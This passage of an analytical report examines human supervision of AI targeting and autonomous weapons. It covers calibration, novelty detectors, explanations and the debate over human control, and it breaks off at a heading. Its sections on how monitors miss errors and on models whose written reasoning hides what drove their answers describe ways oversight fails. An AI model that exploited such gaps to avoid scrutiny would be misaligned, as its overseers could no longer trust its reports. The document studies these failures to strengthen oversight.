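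People can appear to get worse at the job even before they lose any skill. Suppose the machine takes over 75 of the 100 decisions in the earlier example, and the person would have been right on 68 of those. The person was right on 80 overall, so they will be right on only 12 of the remaining 25, or 48 percent. An analyst's average score on all images is therefore a poor predictor of how well that analyst would handle the images the software can't.

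The evidence that people lose skill is weaker. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths of a type that can become cancerous in 28.4 percent of patients during the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 percent during the three months after. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, a habit they might unlearn quickly.

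Pilots seem to lose some skills more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most could still fly well by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. The sample was small, but the result is worrying for weapons because supervising a targeting system consists almost entirely of mental tasks like these.

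A lack of effort could be part of the cause. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction from the AI. That may be a sensible way to save time on any one case, but someone who does it every day gets less practice at judging cases independently. Nobody seems to have published a study that tests targeting analysts before and after their unit adopts AI software. An army could run one cheaply by giving its analysts the same kind of test every six months, without the software.

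### Ways of dividing the work

In most of the experiments the AI gave advice and a person made the whole decision. Armies could divide the work differently.

**The person decides first.** The person has to study each case and gets some practice, and the army gets a record of two separate judgements. But people may still combine the two badly. In one part of the radiology experiment, radiologists judged 50 patients without the AI before seeing its predictions, and their results were part of the data that revealed the two mistakes. This method also saves no time. The AI made the radiologists about 4 percent slower. They took an average of 2.8 minutes per patient, and at that rate one person would need about 47 hours to review 1,000 targets.

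**The machine checks the person.** The software raises an alert only when its answer differs from the person's. In the invented example, it would do so for 25 of the 100 decisions, and a second person could examine those afresh. It would raise no alert for the 5 decisions that the software and the first person both get wrong. They may share many more mistakes if they rely on the same outdated database.

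A fixed rule can settle disagreements without anyone having to work out which partner is right. Suppose troops attack only if the person and the machine both classify an object as a military target. If 18 of the 25 disputed objects are civilian, holding fire is right in those 18 cases. That brings the total of correct decisions to 88, compared with 85 for the machine alone, and no disputed civilian objects are attacked. However, seven military targets escape, which may be acceptable in a planned strike on a building but not when a missile is coming towards a ship.

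**Each does a different part of the task.** Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review tested a fixed division into subtasks, and the average gain in those three could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 update, combinations with some division of labour did better than other combinations when compared with people alone and with whichever partner was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments might explain the difference. A benefit from dividing the work would fit the Hodgkin's disease study, in which a formula combined the doctors' ratings better than the doctors did.

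**The person and the machine judge separate cases.** In the invented example, suppose the machine is confident about 60 decisions and gets 58 of them right, but gets only 27 of the other 40 right. If the person would get 31 of those 40 right, giving them to the person raises the total from 85 to 89. Only one of them judges each case, so there are no disagreements to settle.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a division like this would work best for their radiologists. If missing a disease is harmful enough, people should handle about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's predictions. The results of the fact-checking experiment also favoured letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about, but people did best on the uncertain ones when they could see its prediction. The results therefore differ on whether to show a person the machine's answer, and an army would have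 to test this with its own analysts.

With weapons, giving the machine whole cases could mean letting it attack without approval. A safer option is to let it discard objects that it classifies as civilian with high confidence, while people judge everything else. The radiology experiment offers some support for this, since the AI's predictions helped most when they ruled out a disease with high confidence. But the option works only if the machine's confidence is still reliable in the conditions where it is used, which was not true of the Air Force's experimental targeting program.

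Dividing cases by difficulty also creates the problem that Bainbridge described, because people never see the easy ones. An army could send analysts a random 5 percent of the routine cases with the machine's answer hidden, which would give them 50 to practise on out of every 1,000. Where investigators later learn the right answer, the army could also use these cases to compare the person's accuracy with the machine's.

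## Can a supervisor tell when the machine is likely to be wrong?

A supervisor often can't tell from what the machine reports. In recent tests on satellite and aerial images, software remained overconfident when cloud sharply reduced its accuracy. A detector meant to spot unfamiliar radar images raised many alerts on images the software had classified correctly. Written explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. Better warnings may come from outside the model, such as the age of a record or the opinion of an analyst who hasn't seen the machine's recommendation, but there is little public evidence of how well these work in targeting.

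A person's ability to adapt helps only if they know they need to. Luke Cropsey, an Air Force officer responsible for battle-network programmes, thinks operators can check an AI that has a narrow task because they have "a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. That is plausible in familiar conditions, but in unfamiliar ones the operator's intuition may be as out of date as the software.

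### Confidence scores

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program that was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. Referring only low-confidence cases to a person would probably have failed with this program. If it reported 90 percent confidence for each of 100 images, and only cases below 80 percent went to an analyst, the analyst would receive none and about 75 errors would pass. With a cut-off of 95 percent, the analyst would receive all 100, which is safer but leaves no decisions to the software. The real scores presumably varied, so an analyst might have received a few of the errors.

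Developers can try to correct overconfidence by recalibrating the model. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every score by a constant T before converting the scores to percentages:

confidence in a label = e^(score of that label ÷ T) ÷ sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all labels

They choose the T that best fits a set of labelled images kept out of training. For the picture that scored 6 for "launcher", 3 for "lorry" and 1 for "tank", setting T = 2 lowers the confidence in "launcher" from 95 to 77 percent. This changes the stated confidence but not the order of the labels, so the model gives the same answers as before, as *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) points out.

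The unfamiliar picture, whose scores were all five points lower, also gets 77 percent, because dividing by the same T treats both pictures alike.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 models on four collections of satellite and aerial images, adding artificial cloud at five levels. Average accuracy was 84 percent on clear images, 34 percent at the third level and 15 percent at the fifth. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, reached 40.0 percentage points at the third level for models first trained on satellite or aerial images. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clear images, left it at 40.3. Models first trained on ordinary photographs were less overconfident, with an error of about 24 points before scaling and 25 after.

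Lehmann and colleagues also tested referral directly by setting aside the 10 percent of images with the lowest confidence. As the cloud thickened, the gain in accuracy shrank to nothing because too many errors had high confidence.

Nobody could classify land hidden under complete cloud, so the low accuracy is unsurprising, but it is worrying that confidence didn't fall far enough with it. A person looking at the image would notice the cloud, but might not notice a new variant of a familiar vehicle, and recalibration doesn't reliably help there either. In one test in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), temperature scaling reduced the calibration error for new subtypes only from 21.7 points to 17.8, while the error after scaling was 1.4 for subtypes of the same categories that were in the training data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that under severe shifts, recalibrated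 models were sometimes worse calibrated than models that hadn't been recalibrated.

Developers can correct for some changes by giving certain calibration images more weight. If snow appears in 5 percent of the calibration images but 80 percent of the new ones, they can count each snowy calibration image 16 times and each of the others about a fifth of a time. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), this kind of correction requires that the right label for a given input has not changed and that the calibration set covers the new kinds of input. The method can therefore help when a known condition becomes more common, but not when a condition is new, because there are no calibration images of it to weight.

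With enough labelled images from the new sensor, developers could have lowered the Air Force program's confidence to about 25 percent. Under the referral rule, nearly everything would then have gone to people. Those referrals would have been correct, but the analysts still wouldn't have known which 25 percent of the program's answers were right.

### Novelty detectors

A novelty detector scores how much an image differs from the training data and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Many detectors compute the score from the list of numbers that a classifier produces for each image before choosing a label. Images that share the features the classifier uses get similar lists. The detector finds the training image whose list is closest to the new image's list and uses the distance between the two as the score.

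Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested a detector for unfamiliar images using radar images of military vehicles. The team, which included US Navy and Air Force researchers, trained classifiers on simulated images with heavy random noise added. They set the detector to flag about 1 percent of such images, then tested it on other kinds of image with four versions of the classifier.

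| Test images | Flagged as novel | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar viewing angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, much steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The classifiers accurately classified the simulated images without noise, even though these differed from the training images, so most alerts on them would have wasted an analyst's time. At the steep angle, the version with the most alerts was also the most accurate, but that test had only 114 images of two vehicle types.

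The detector also missed errors. On the real images from a similar angle, the weakest classifier got 417 of 1,345 wrong, and the detector flagged about 194 of those mistakes. The alerts had some value, since the classifier was wrong on 48 percent of the flagged images and 24 percent of the others. But a supervisor who checked only the flagged images would have missed more than half of the mistakes. Rainey and colleagues conclude that novelty can't be used as a proxy for accuracy.

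Developers can instead train several models on the same data from different random starting points and check whether they disagree. The models should mostly agree on familiar images, because the training data constrain their answers there, and may diverge on others. However, the tests on distorted photographs showed that models often make similar errors, so they can agree on a wrong answer. Lehmann and colleagues combined five versions of each model, which only partly reduced overconfidence and, for one model, made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. The five versions differed only in their final layer, so disagreement among fully separate models might be a better sign of error.

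Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, trained 25 separate models for each amount of real radar data they tested, aiming to reject "confusers", vehicles the system isn't supposed to recognise. Their rule averages how strongly the models respond internally to an image, rather than counting disagreements between them, and rejects the image if the average is too low. They also trained the models on a few confusers labelled only as "unknown", then tested them on confuser types that weren't in the training data.

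A third method uses a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images. It should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is unfamiliar. But a strange vehicle that fills 1 percent of an overhead image adds little to the total error, while an unusual but harmless field pattern can add a lot.

With all three methods, someone has to choose between false alarms and misses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images are novel. A sensitive setting catches 18 of them but also flags 5 percent of the other 980, giving 67 alerts, 49 of them false. A stricter setting catches 12 and flags 1 percent of the rest, giving about 22 alerts, but misses 8 novel images. The sensitive setting is safer only if people keep reading the alerts. Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly set alerts aside. Flynn and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the share of confusers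 caught minus the share of real targets rejected, which weights the two rates equally. An army that considers attacking a bus worse than missing a launcher would want a different threshold.

Published scores can make detectors look better than they would be in use. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), which tests radar recognition under jamming, reports that its system accepted 99.75 percent of known targets. It also reports a 90.53 percent chance that the system rates a random unknown target as more novel than a random known one. Neither figure shows how many unknown targets the system would reject at the setting where it accepts 99.75 percent of known ones. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) uses a more useful measure, the share of unknown objects that a detector wrongly accepts as known when it is set to accept 95 percent of known ones. That share was almost 60 percent for one method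 from 2020.

Software that searches a large image usually gives novelty scores only to the objects it has found, so a vehicle it overlooks produces no alert. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) therefore counts overlooked objects separately from those the software mistakes for something familiar.

### What explanations show

An operator might see a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced the model, which can expose shortcuts. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) cites a study in which Heiligers and Huizing used heatmaps on a radar classifier that was right 97.6 percent of the time. The heatmaps showed that the classifier relied on the background for 6 of 10 vehicle types.

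But a heatmap doesn't show whether the label is right. If the model mistakes a crane lorry for a rocket launcher, the heatmap may still centre on the lorry, where the operator would expect it. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, add that finding patterns in heatmaps requires inspecting many images by hand. At TNO, a Dutch research organisation, they tried models that link pictures with text to group a classifier's errors and describe what the images in each group have in common. For military vehicles, the descriptions of different groups overlapped. One of their classifiers was right 81, 88 and 45 percent of the time on three videos from Ukraine, a variation they attribute to video quality. A warning that the software does badly on poor video might help an operator more than a heatmap on every image.

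Hiding part of an image is a more direct test. Shaya cites an experiment by Belloni and colleagues in which removing the background cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98 to 33 percent, almost as much as hiding the vehicle, which cut it to 27 percent. The altered images were unfamiliar to the classifier, which may explain part of both drops. Shaya avoided this problem by training separate classifiers on images of the vehicle alone. In new surroundings, they were right 30.8 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for classifiers that used the whole image, so the background was causing some of the errors.

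Language models can also give reasons in words and list their sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested reasons and sources with 308 people, who each answered eight difficult factual questions with an AI's help. The AI's answer was wrong half the time.

| What people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
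|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether its answer was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, even though people opened a source only about 28 percent of the time when there was no explanation. When people saw only the answer, they agreed with the AI more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This probably reflects the choice of questions, since fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered each one correctly.

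The best display depends on its purpose. If the AI were right 90 percent of the time and people behaved the same way, they would answer about 74 percent of questions correctly with explanations and sources, and 69 percent with sources alone. But they would reject only 23 percent of the AI's wrong answers with explanations and sources, compared with 32 percent with sources alone. An army that keeps a person mainly to stop wrongful attacks may therefore prefer to show sources alone, despite the lower overall accuracy.

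People followed the AI's wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, but only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations did. In one, the AI wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. The questions were trivia with no lives at stake, and the AI's answers dated from 2024. No comparable experiment with targeting staff seems to be public.

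### Do written reasons reflect what drove the answer?

Even a sensible explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), written reasoning is faithful only if the information in the question affects the answer through that reasoning. One test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably got the answer some other way.

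Researchers also plant hints, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours one answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that hints can change a model's answers even when its reasoning never mentions them. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time.

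A model's failure to mention a hint may be weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it seems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that a model can mention a hint that had no influence on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. It also cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues in which models often kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. An operator should therefore probably trust the written steps of a long fuel calculation more than the reasons a model gives for a quick classification.

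In targeting, an old database entry that calls a building military could act like a planted hint. The model's written explanation might list fences and parked vehicles even though the entry determined the recommendation. A supervisor could run the software several times with the entry and several times without it. If the recommendation usually disappears without the entry, it depends on that entry, regardless of the written explanation.

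An explanation can accurately report the reason for a choice even when the reason is bad. For example, "The database lists this building as military" would have been an accurate explanation for choosing the school in Minab.

### Warnings that don't depend on the model

An aircraft's systems record the angle from which a sensor views the ground, and developers know which angles they used in training, so a supervisor could compare the two. In Shaya's results on 40 types of civilian vehicle, accuracy fell as the gap between them grew. When the model trained on only one angle, its accuracy at that angle was 83 to 89 percent. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. The gap is only a rough guide, because accuracy at 15 degrees ranged from 37 to 73 percent. But even a rough guide would probably have warned the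 users of the Air Force program, whose new sensor looked almost straight down.

The rule should apply to each type of vehicle separately. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy was 22.4 percent when the training set had no images of any vehicle at the test angle. When it had such images for most vehicles, accuracy on the rest fell to 9.0 percent, because the software mostly mistook them for vehicles that did have training images from that angle. In a war, a vehicle without such images could easily be a new enemy type.

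A target display could show when someone last looked at the site, separately from when someone last edited the record. If it shows only the edit date, a corrected spelling can make a ten-year-old assessment look new. If 3 percent of the military sites in a database changed use each year, about 26 percent of the records would be wrong after ten years, even if all of them were right at the start. An army could estimate the real rate by checking a sample of old records against recent images.

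The display should also trace each claim to its original source, so that five reports from one informant appear as one source. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for an automatic check against public maps such as Google Maps, which would add a source independent of the military database. An enemy might label a base as a school on the map to protect it, so a mismatch would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove that the building is civilian.

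**Disagreement between sensors.** Suppose one program uses radar and another uses a camera to label vehicles as military or civilian. Each is right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 18 of 100 vehicles and make the same mistake on only one, so checking the disagreements would catch nearly every error. The operator can do this only if the display shows both labels, because software that merges them may hide the conflict. But a good decoy can fool both sensors, and separate signals can both be wrong by chance, as happened with the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003.

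Someone who has seen the machine's answer can't give a fully independent opinion. A second analyst could review the images and reports without seeing the machine's recommendation, its confidence score or the first analyst's view. The second analyst also should not see the old database label, at least until they have written down a judgement, because otherwise both analysts may repeat it.

Blind review of every target may take too long, but the random blind cases that keep analysts in practice could also show that something has changed. Suppose an analyst had labelled just 10 of the Air Force program's images, all correctly, without seeing the program's answers. If the program were right 90 percent of the time, it would match the analyst on five or fewer images in only about one in 600 such checks, but if it were right 25 percent of the time, it would do so in 98 percent of them.

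## What does the evidence imply for human control of autonomous weapons?

The evidence supports human control of autonomous weapons, but it favours decisions made before an attack over a supervisor's last-second veto. Commanders can restrict where, for how long and against what a weapon operates, and these limits don't depend on anyone noticing an error in time. Some critics think a machine should never decide to kill, however accurate it is, and performance tests can't settle whether they are right. States haven't agreed on binding rules. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

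### From adaptability to control

The usual argument for a human supervisor is that people adapt to unfamiliar situations better than machines do, and that an autonomous weapon will eventually face such a situation. But the supervisor can help only if they notice that something is wrong and have time to act.

Suppose autonomous weapons would attack the wrong thing in 100 unfamiliar situations. In this invented example, the supervisor notices something odd in 50 of them, has time to act in 30 of those 50, and makes the right decision in 24 of those 30. Supervision prevents 24 of the 100 errors. Perfect judgement would raise that to 30, while noticing every unfamiliar situation would raise it to 48 if the other rates stayed the same. Human adaptability may therefore not be what limits the value of supervision.

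Whether people adapt better also depends on the machine. The best language models and planning programs have outperformed people on some unfamiliar tasks, but a small drone usually carries a much narrower program. The argument that people adapt better is therefore strongest for small, cheap munitions. But these are also among the hardest weapons to supervise, because an army may launch hundreds at once and lose contact with many of them.

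A weapon used for long enough will almost certainly encounter something unfamiliar, because enemies deliberately change their decoys and camouflage. Commanders can partly control how often this happens by choosing where and for how long the weapon operates. A weapon that searches a patch of open sea for two hours will probably encounter fewer surprises than one that patrols a city for a week.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the supervisor will notice when improvisation is needed. Even people who improvise very well can be poor at noticing this, and people who watch a screen for hours become inattentive. Confidence scores and novelty detectors also missed many errors in tests.

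Human review can be worthwhile even in familiar situations, as it would have been for the school in Minab. The case for checking planned targets therefore doesn't depend on whether people handle unfamiliar ones better than machines do.

### How much time there is

For planned attacks on fixed targets, lack of time is mostly a staffing problem. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours. To finish in one day, a military needs about 14 reviewers working at any given time, or 42 people in eight-hour shifts. If a second person independently reviews every target, it needs 84. A military that can attack more than 1,000 targets in a day, as US forces did in Iran, could presumably find 84 analysts. It could also start the reviews earlier, since the targets stay in place.

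Actual reviews can be much shorter. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that people using targeting software could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. At that rate, one person could get through all 1,000 in twelve and a half hours. In 45 seconds a reviewer can read a label but has little time to open a second database or look for a playground. Rereading an outdated entry for 20 minutes would add little, so more time helps only if the reviewer has new information to examine.

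In missile defence, extra staff can't solve the problem. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that comes into view 12 kilometres from a ship will arrive in 40 seconds. If the ship's interceptor needs 25 seconds to launch and reach the missile at a safe distance, the crew has 15 seconds to decide. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew has 1.5 seconds for each, slightly less than the pilots in the 1951 report by Fitts's group took to begin moving their controls.

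Nobody can properly review each shot at that speed, so the crew mainly decides when to switch on the automatic mode and what it may fire at. They could restrict it to objects that fly low, fast and straight towards the ship, which would exclude nearly all civilian aircraft. Such criteria are useful only if they are narrow, and the ones that the British Tornado met in 2003 were too broad.

When a weapon loses its radio link, there may be plenty of time for a person to make a decision, but nobody can communicate it to the weapon. The weapon can break off the attack, continue towards a target that a person has already chosen, or search for a target by itself. Continuing makes sense only while the person's decision is still valid.

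Suppose an operator approves an attack on a lorry, and the drone then loses both its link to the operator and sight of the lorry. If the lorry can travel at up to 15 metres a second, after one minute it could be anywhere within 900 metres of where it was last seen, an area of about 2.5 square kilometres. After ten minutes the area is about 250 square kilometres, which might contain a hundred times as many similar lorries. An approval should therefore expire, and it should expire sooner for a moving target than for a fixed one such as a bridge.

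### Heller's case against relying on people

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks supporters of human control have an idealised person in mind. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that real soldiers are biased, tired, frightened and angry, and that machines will eventually comply with the laws of war better than they do.

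In a 1993 study he cites, Perrin, Barnett and Walrath asked trained naval officers to judge the threat from approaching aircraft in six simulated scenarios of 18 minutes each. The officers had to combine information such as radar emissions, airline schedules, radio intercepts and changes in altitude and speed. They ignored how common each kind of aircraft was and how reliable each source was, and they gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions. The order in which the evidence arrived also affected their judgements. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

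This task is much closer to a lethal decision than the tasks in the studies of doctors and admissions committees, and it resembles the situation on the USS Vincennes. The study is good evidence that people combine information badly under such conditions, but it doesn't show that software would have done better, because Heller reports no machine doing the same task.

Heller thinks human supervision doesn't solve the problem, because supervisors may accept the machine's recommendations too readily or reject good ones, and they can't stay fully alert for hours. He expects these failures to get worse as weapons become more reliable, because people check reliable machines less, and as weapons become faster and operate in swarms. He cites the USS Vincennes as a case of people distrusting a good machine, but this example is doubtful because the crew seem to have misread the ship's data, not rejected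 it.

His alternative is "meaningful human certification", in which people make the important decisions before combat, when they program and activate a weapon. He is probably right that they would be less frightened and less rushed then than during the fighting. But the planners of the Minab strike also worked before combat began, and an outdated record still misled them. A calm decision based on bad information can also do more harm than a panicked one, because the weapon may apply it repeatedly.

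### The replies

Schwarz and Renic accept that people are flawed and that having a person merely watch a weapon doesn't solve every problem. They object that Heller compares real people with an imaginary machine. For example, his evidence on machine vision includes one company's claim of 94.78 percent accuracy at recognising objects and another's claim that it can detect weapons with nearly 95 percent certainty. The second figure comes from a promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls and hotels.

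This criticism is fair. The independent tests on distorted photographs are better evidence for Heller's view, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether a weapon attacks lawfully. Schwarz and Renic also write that AI is mainly useful for narrow tasks in closed settings. That claim looks dated for large language models after the game results of 2026, but not for the programs in small munitions.

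In his answer, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular situation only if the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would, and that the state has to prove this. He doesn't require the weapon to be perfect. He thinks weapons may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but that in close fighting in dense cities, this could take decades or never happen.

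Proving that a weapon makes fewer errors than soldiers would take a lot of testing. If a weapon makes no errors in n independent trials, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n. If soldiers wrongly attack in one case in 100, it would therefore take about 300 trials without an error to show that the weapon is better. If they wrongly attack in only one case in 1,000, it would take about 3,000. These trials count only if they resemble the conditions of use, so the army could have to start again if the enemy introduced a new decoy.

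No one seems to know the soldiers' error rate either. Marta Bo, another critic Heller answers, points out that there are no clear benchmarks for human targeting decisions. Heller replies that psychologists have learned a good deal about when soldiers make mistakes, and that there are statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. But neither the research nor the statistics give the number of wrongful attacks per thousand decisions, which his own standard would require.

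Heller also argues that objections about training data apply to people too. No army can train a soldier for every situation, and a machine can practise more often, without sleep and without anyone having to simulate the fear of death. But this extra practice helps mainly with situations the designers think of.

Soldiers and autonomous weapons can also have the same average error rate but differ in how often their errors happen together. Suppose both attack wrongly 2 percent of the time. If the soldiers' errors are unrelated, 100 soldiers making one attack each will make about two errors per operation. A hundred identical weapons might make no errors in 98 operations out of 100, but all attack the wrong thing in the other two because civilians have begun to use a vehicle that looks like a target. Real soldiers share some errors too, as the reviewers in Minab did, so the difference is smaller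 in practice.

Heller concludes that people should be in the loop only when we can't trust the weapon. This fits the experiments in which people worsened results by overruling a machine that performed better than they did. But someone still has to judge whether the weapon can be trusted in the current situation, and supervisors find that hard.

### Why better predictions may need more judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2022) defend human involvement on grounds that don't depend on people being better at recognising targets. They distinguish prediction (using data to fill in missing information) from judgement (deciding what matters and how much). By making predictions cheaper, AI makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, because people need both to make use of predictions.

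On this view, automation works well where the data are good and everyone agrees on the goal, as in some logistics work. War often lacks both, because an enemy hides or fakes the data and a commander may have to choose between destroying a launcher and protecting people nearby. As software finds more targets, someone has to make that choice more often.

The choice of a bullet for the Denver police fits this argument well, because policymakers set the criteria and experts supplied the ratings. Under this argument, people would also make their decisions when they have time, since a headquarters can decide before a battle how much risk to civilians it will accept.

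However, the argument shows that human judgement is important without showing that people are good at it. The people behind the opening strikes on Iran set aside warnings about old intelligence. Language models also now attempt some of the work this division leaves to people, such as working out what a mission requires, and it is unclear whether people do it better.

### If the machine made fewer mistakes

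Heller would use an autonomous weapon in an operation if tests showed that it would kill five civilians where soldiers would kill ten. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, would not use it even then. Heller quotes him as writing that a machine can't do justice to the decision to use force "even if it may be more accurate than humans". Heyns thought a person should decide afresh each time.

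Schwarz and Renic defend a similar position. A machine does not understand what a life is worth or what a violent death means, and they think someone who takes a life should be able to understand and take responsibility for it. People accept similar limits elsewhere, which is one reason to take this position seriously. Few would let a formula convict defendants without a judge or jury, even if it made fewer errors.

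Heller replies that the weapon doesn't decide anything, because it carries out rules people gave it. Schwarz and Renic doubt that programming a weapon is the same as choosing to kill a particular person, when the programmer can't know whom it will attack. Heller's harder question is why the five extra civilians should die to preserve a human decision. People who hold the moral view have to accept those deaths if they occur, or argue that these weapons would lead to more killing in other ways, for example by making wars easier to start. Heller considers that last argument the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons.

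Better software could remove the need for a person if the worry is accuracy, but not if it is moral responsibility. But a supervisor who spends 45 seconds on each target would not satisfy Heyns's demand for a fresh decision. A person with no time to consider the case contributes very little to accuracy or responsibility.

### What each control requires

| Control | What has to be true for it to work | Where it is weakest |
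|---|---|---|
| Approval of every attack | The reviewer has time and information of their own | Missile defence, lost radio links |
| Limits on place, duration and target type | The commander knows the area beforehand | Areas where conditions change quickly |
| Power to abort | The link works and someone notices the error | Many attacks at the same moment |
| Testing before use | The tests resemble the conditions of use | New enemy tactics |
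| Prohibition | States comply and can do without the weapon | Threats too fast for a person to stop |

Heyns's view requires a human to approve every attack, which is manageable for planned strikes. The argument about performance also supports such approval, provided that reviewers see more than the machine's own evidence. Testing matters most for Heller's argument, because without it a state can't show that its weapon does as well as soldiers. Goldfarb and Lindsay's reasoning fits limits that a commander sets in advance, because choosing them requires judgement.

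These limits can prevent more wrongful attacks than better software can. Suppose a weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target. If it meets five civilian vehicles on an empty stretch of front, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.005. If it meets 5,000 on a city road, the expected number is 5. Software that made a tenth as many mistakes would reduce the city figure to 0.5, which is still a hundred times the figure for the front with the original software. The limits also work without a radio link, as long as the weapon can determine its location, which jamming can make difficult.

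The power to abort attacks does little to prevent a single error, but it can stop the error from being repeated. If 100 weapons attack one after another, a minute apart, and a supervisor sees after the third attack that they are hitting buses, the supervisor can prevent the other 97. If all 100 attack at once, the supervisor sees the error too late to prevent any of the attacks. A commander can therefore give the supervisor time to intervene by spacing out the attacks, although this also gives the enemy time to react.

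### US policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Its definition of an autonomous weapon, which Heller quotes, includes weapons that can select and attack targets without further input, even if an operator watches them and can override them.

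The directive relies heavily on controls before use. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. Testers must check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. The weapon must keep to the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or else stop or request further input from the operator. Certain supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need the senior review, which makes sense given how little time their crews have to react.

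As written, these rules match much of what the evidence supports. Outsiders can't tell how strictly officials apply them, because most of the reviews and test results are not public. The revised definitions that the president ordered in June 2026 were due in early September. They could change which systems need a review, even if the requirements for reviewed systems stay the same.

The United States opposes a fixed international formula for human control. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, US delegates have consistently rejected phrases such as "meaningful human control" in the UN talks. One practical argument for this position is that the right kind of control for a ship under missile attack is wrong for a planned strike on a building. But a flexible standard makes it harder to tell when a state has broken it.

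Reliability was also an issue in a public dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude is part of Maven. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. In a statement that February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence but that current frontier models weren't reliable enough to power them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability, but that the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

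Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department didn't want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. It was asking to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Neither man claimed that the model could safely run such a weapon, so they disagreed less about reliability than the dispute might suggest. They disagreed about whether a supplier's contract should rule out this use or whether the law and the Pentagon's own policy were enough.

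Amodei's argument is about performance, so it would no longer hold if the models became reliable enough. It doesn't rest on the view that machines must never decide to kill. He gave no error rates for a targeting task. A developer knows its model's weaknesses better than most outsiders, but it has a reputation to protect. Independent tests would be stronger evidence than either side's word.

### The Red Cross position

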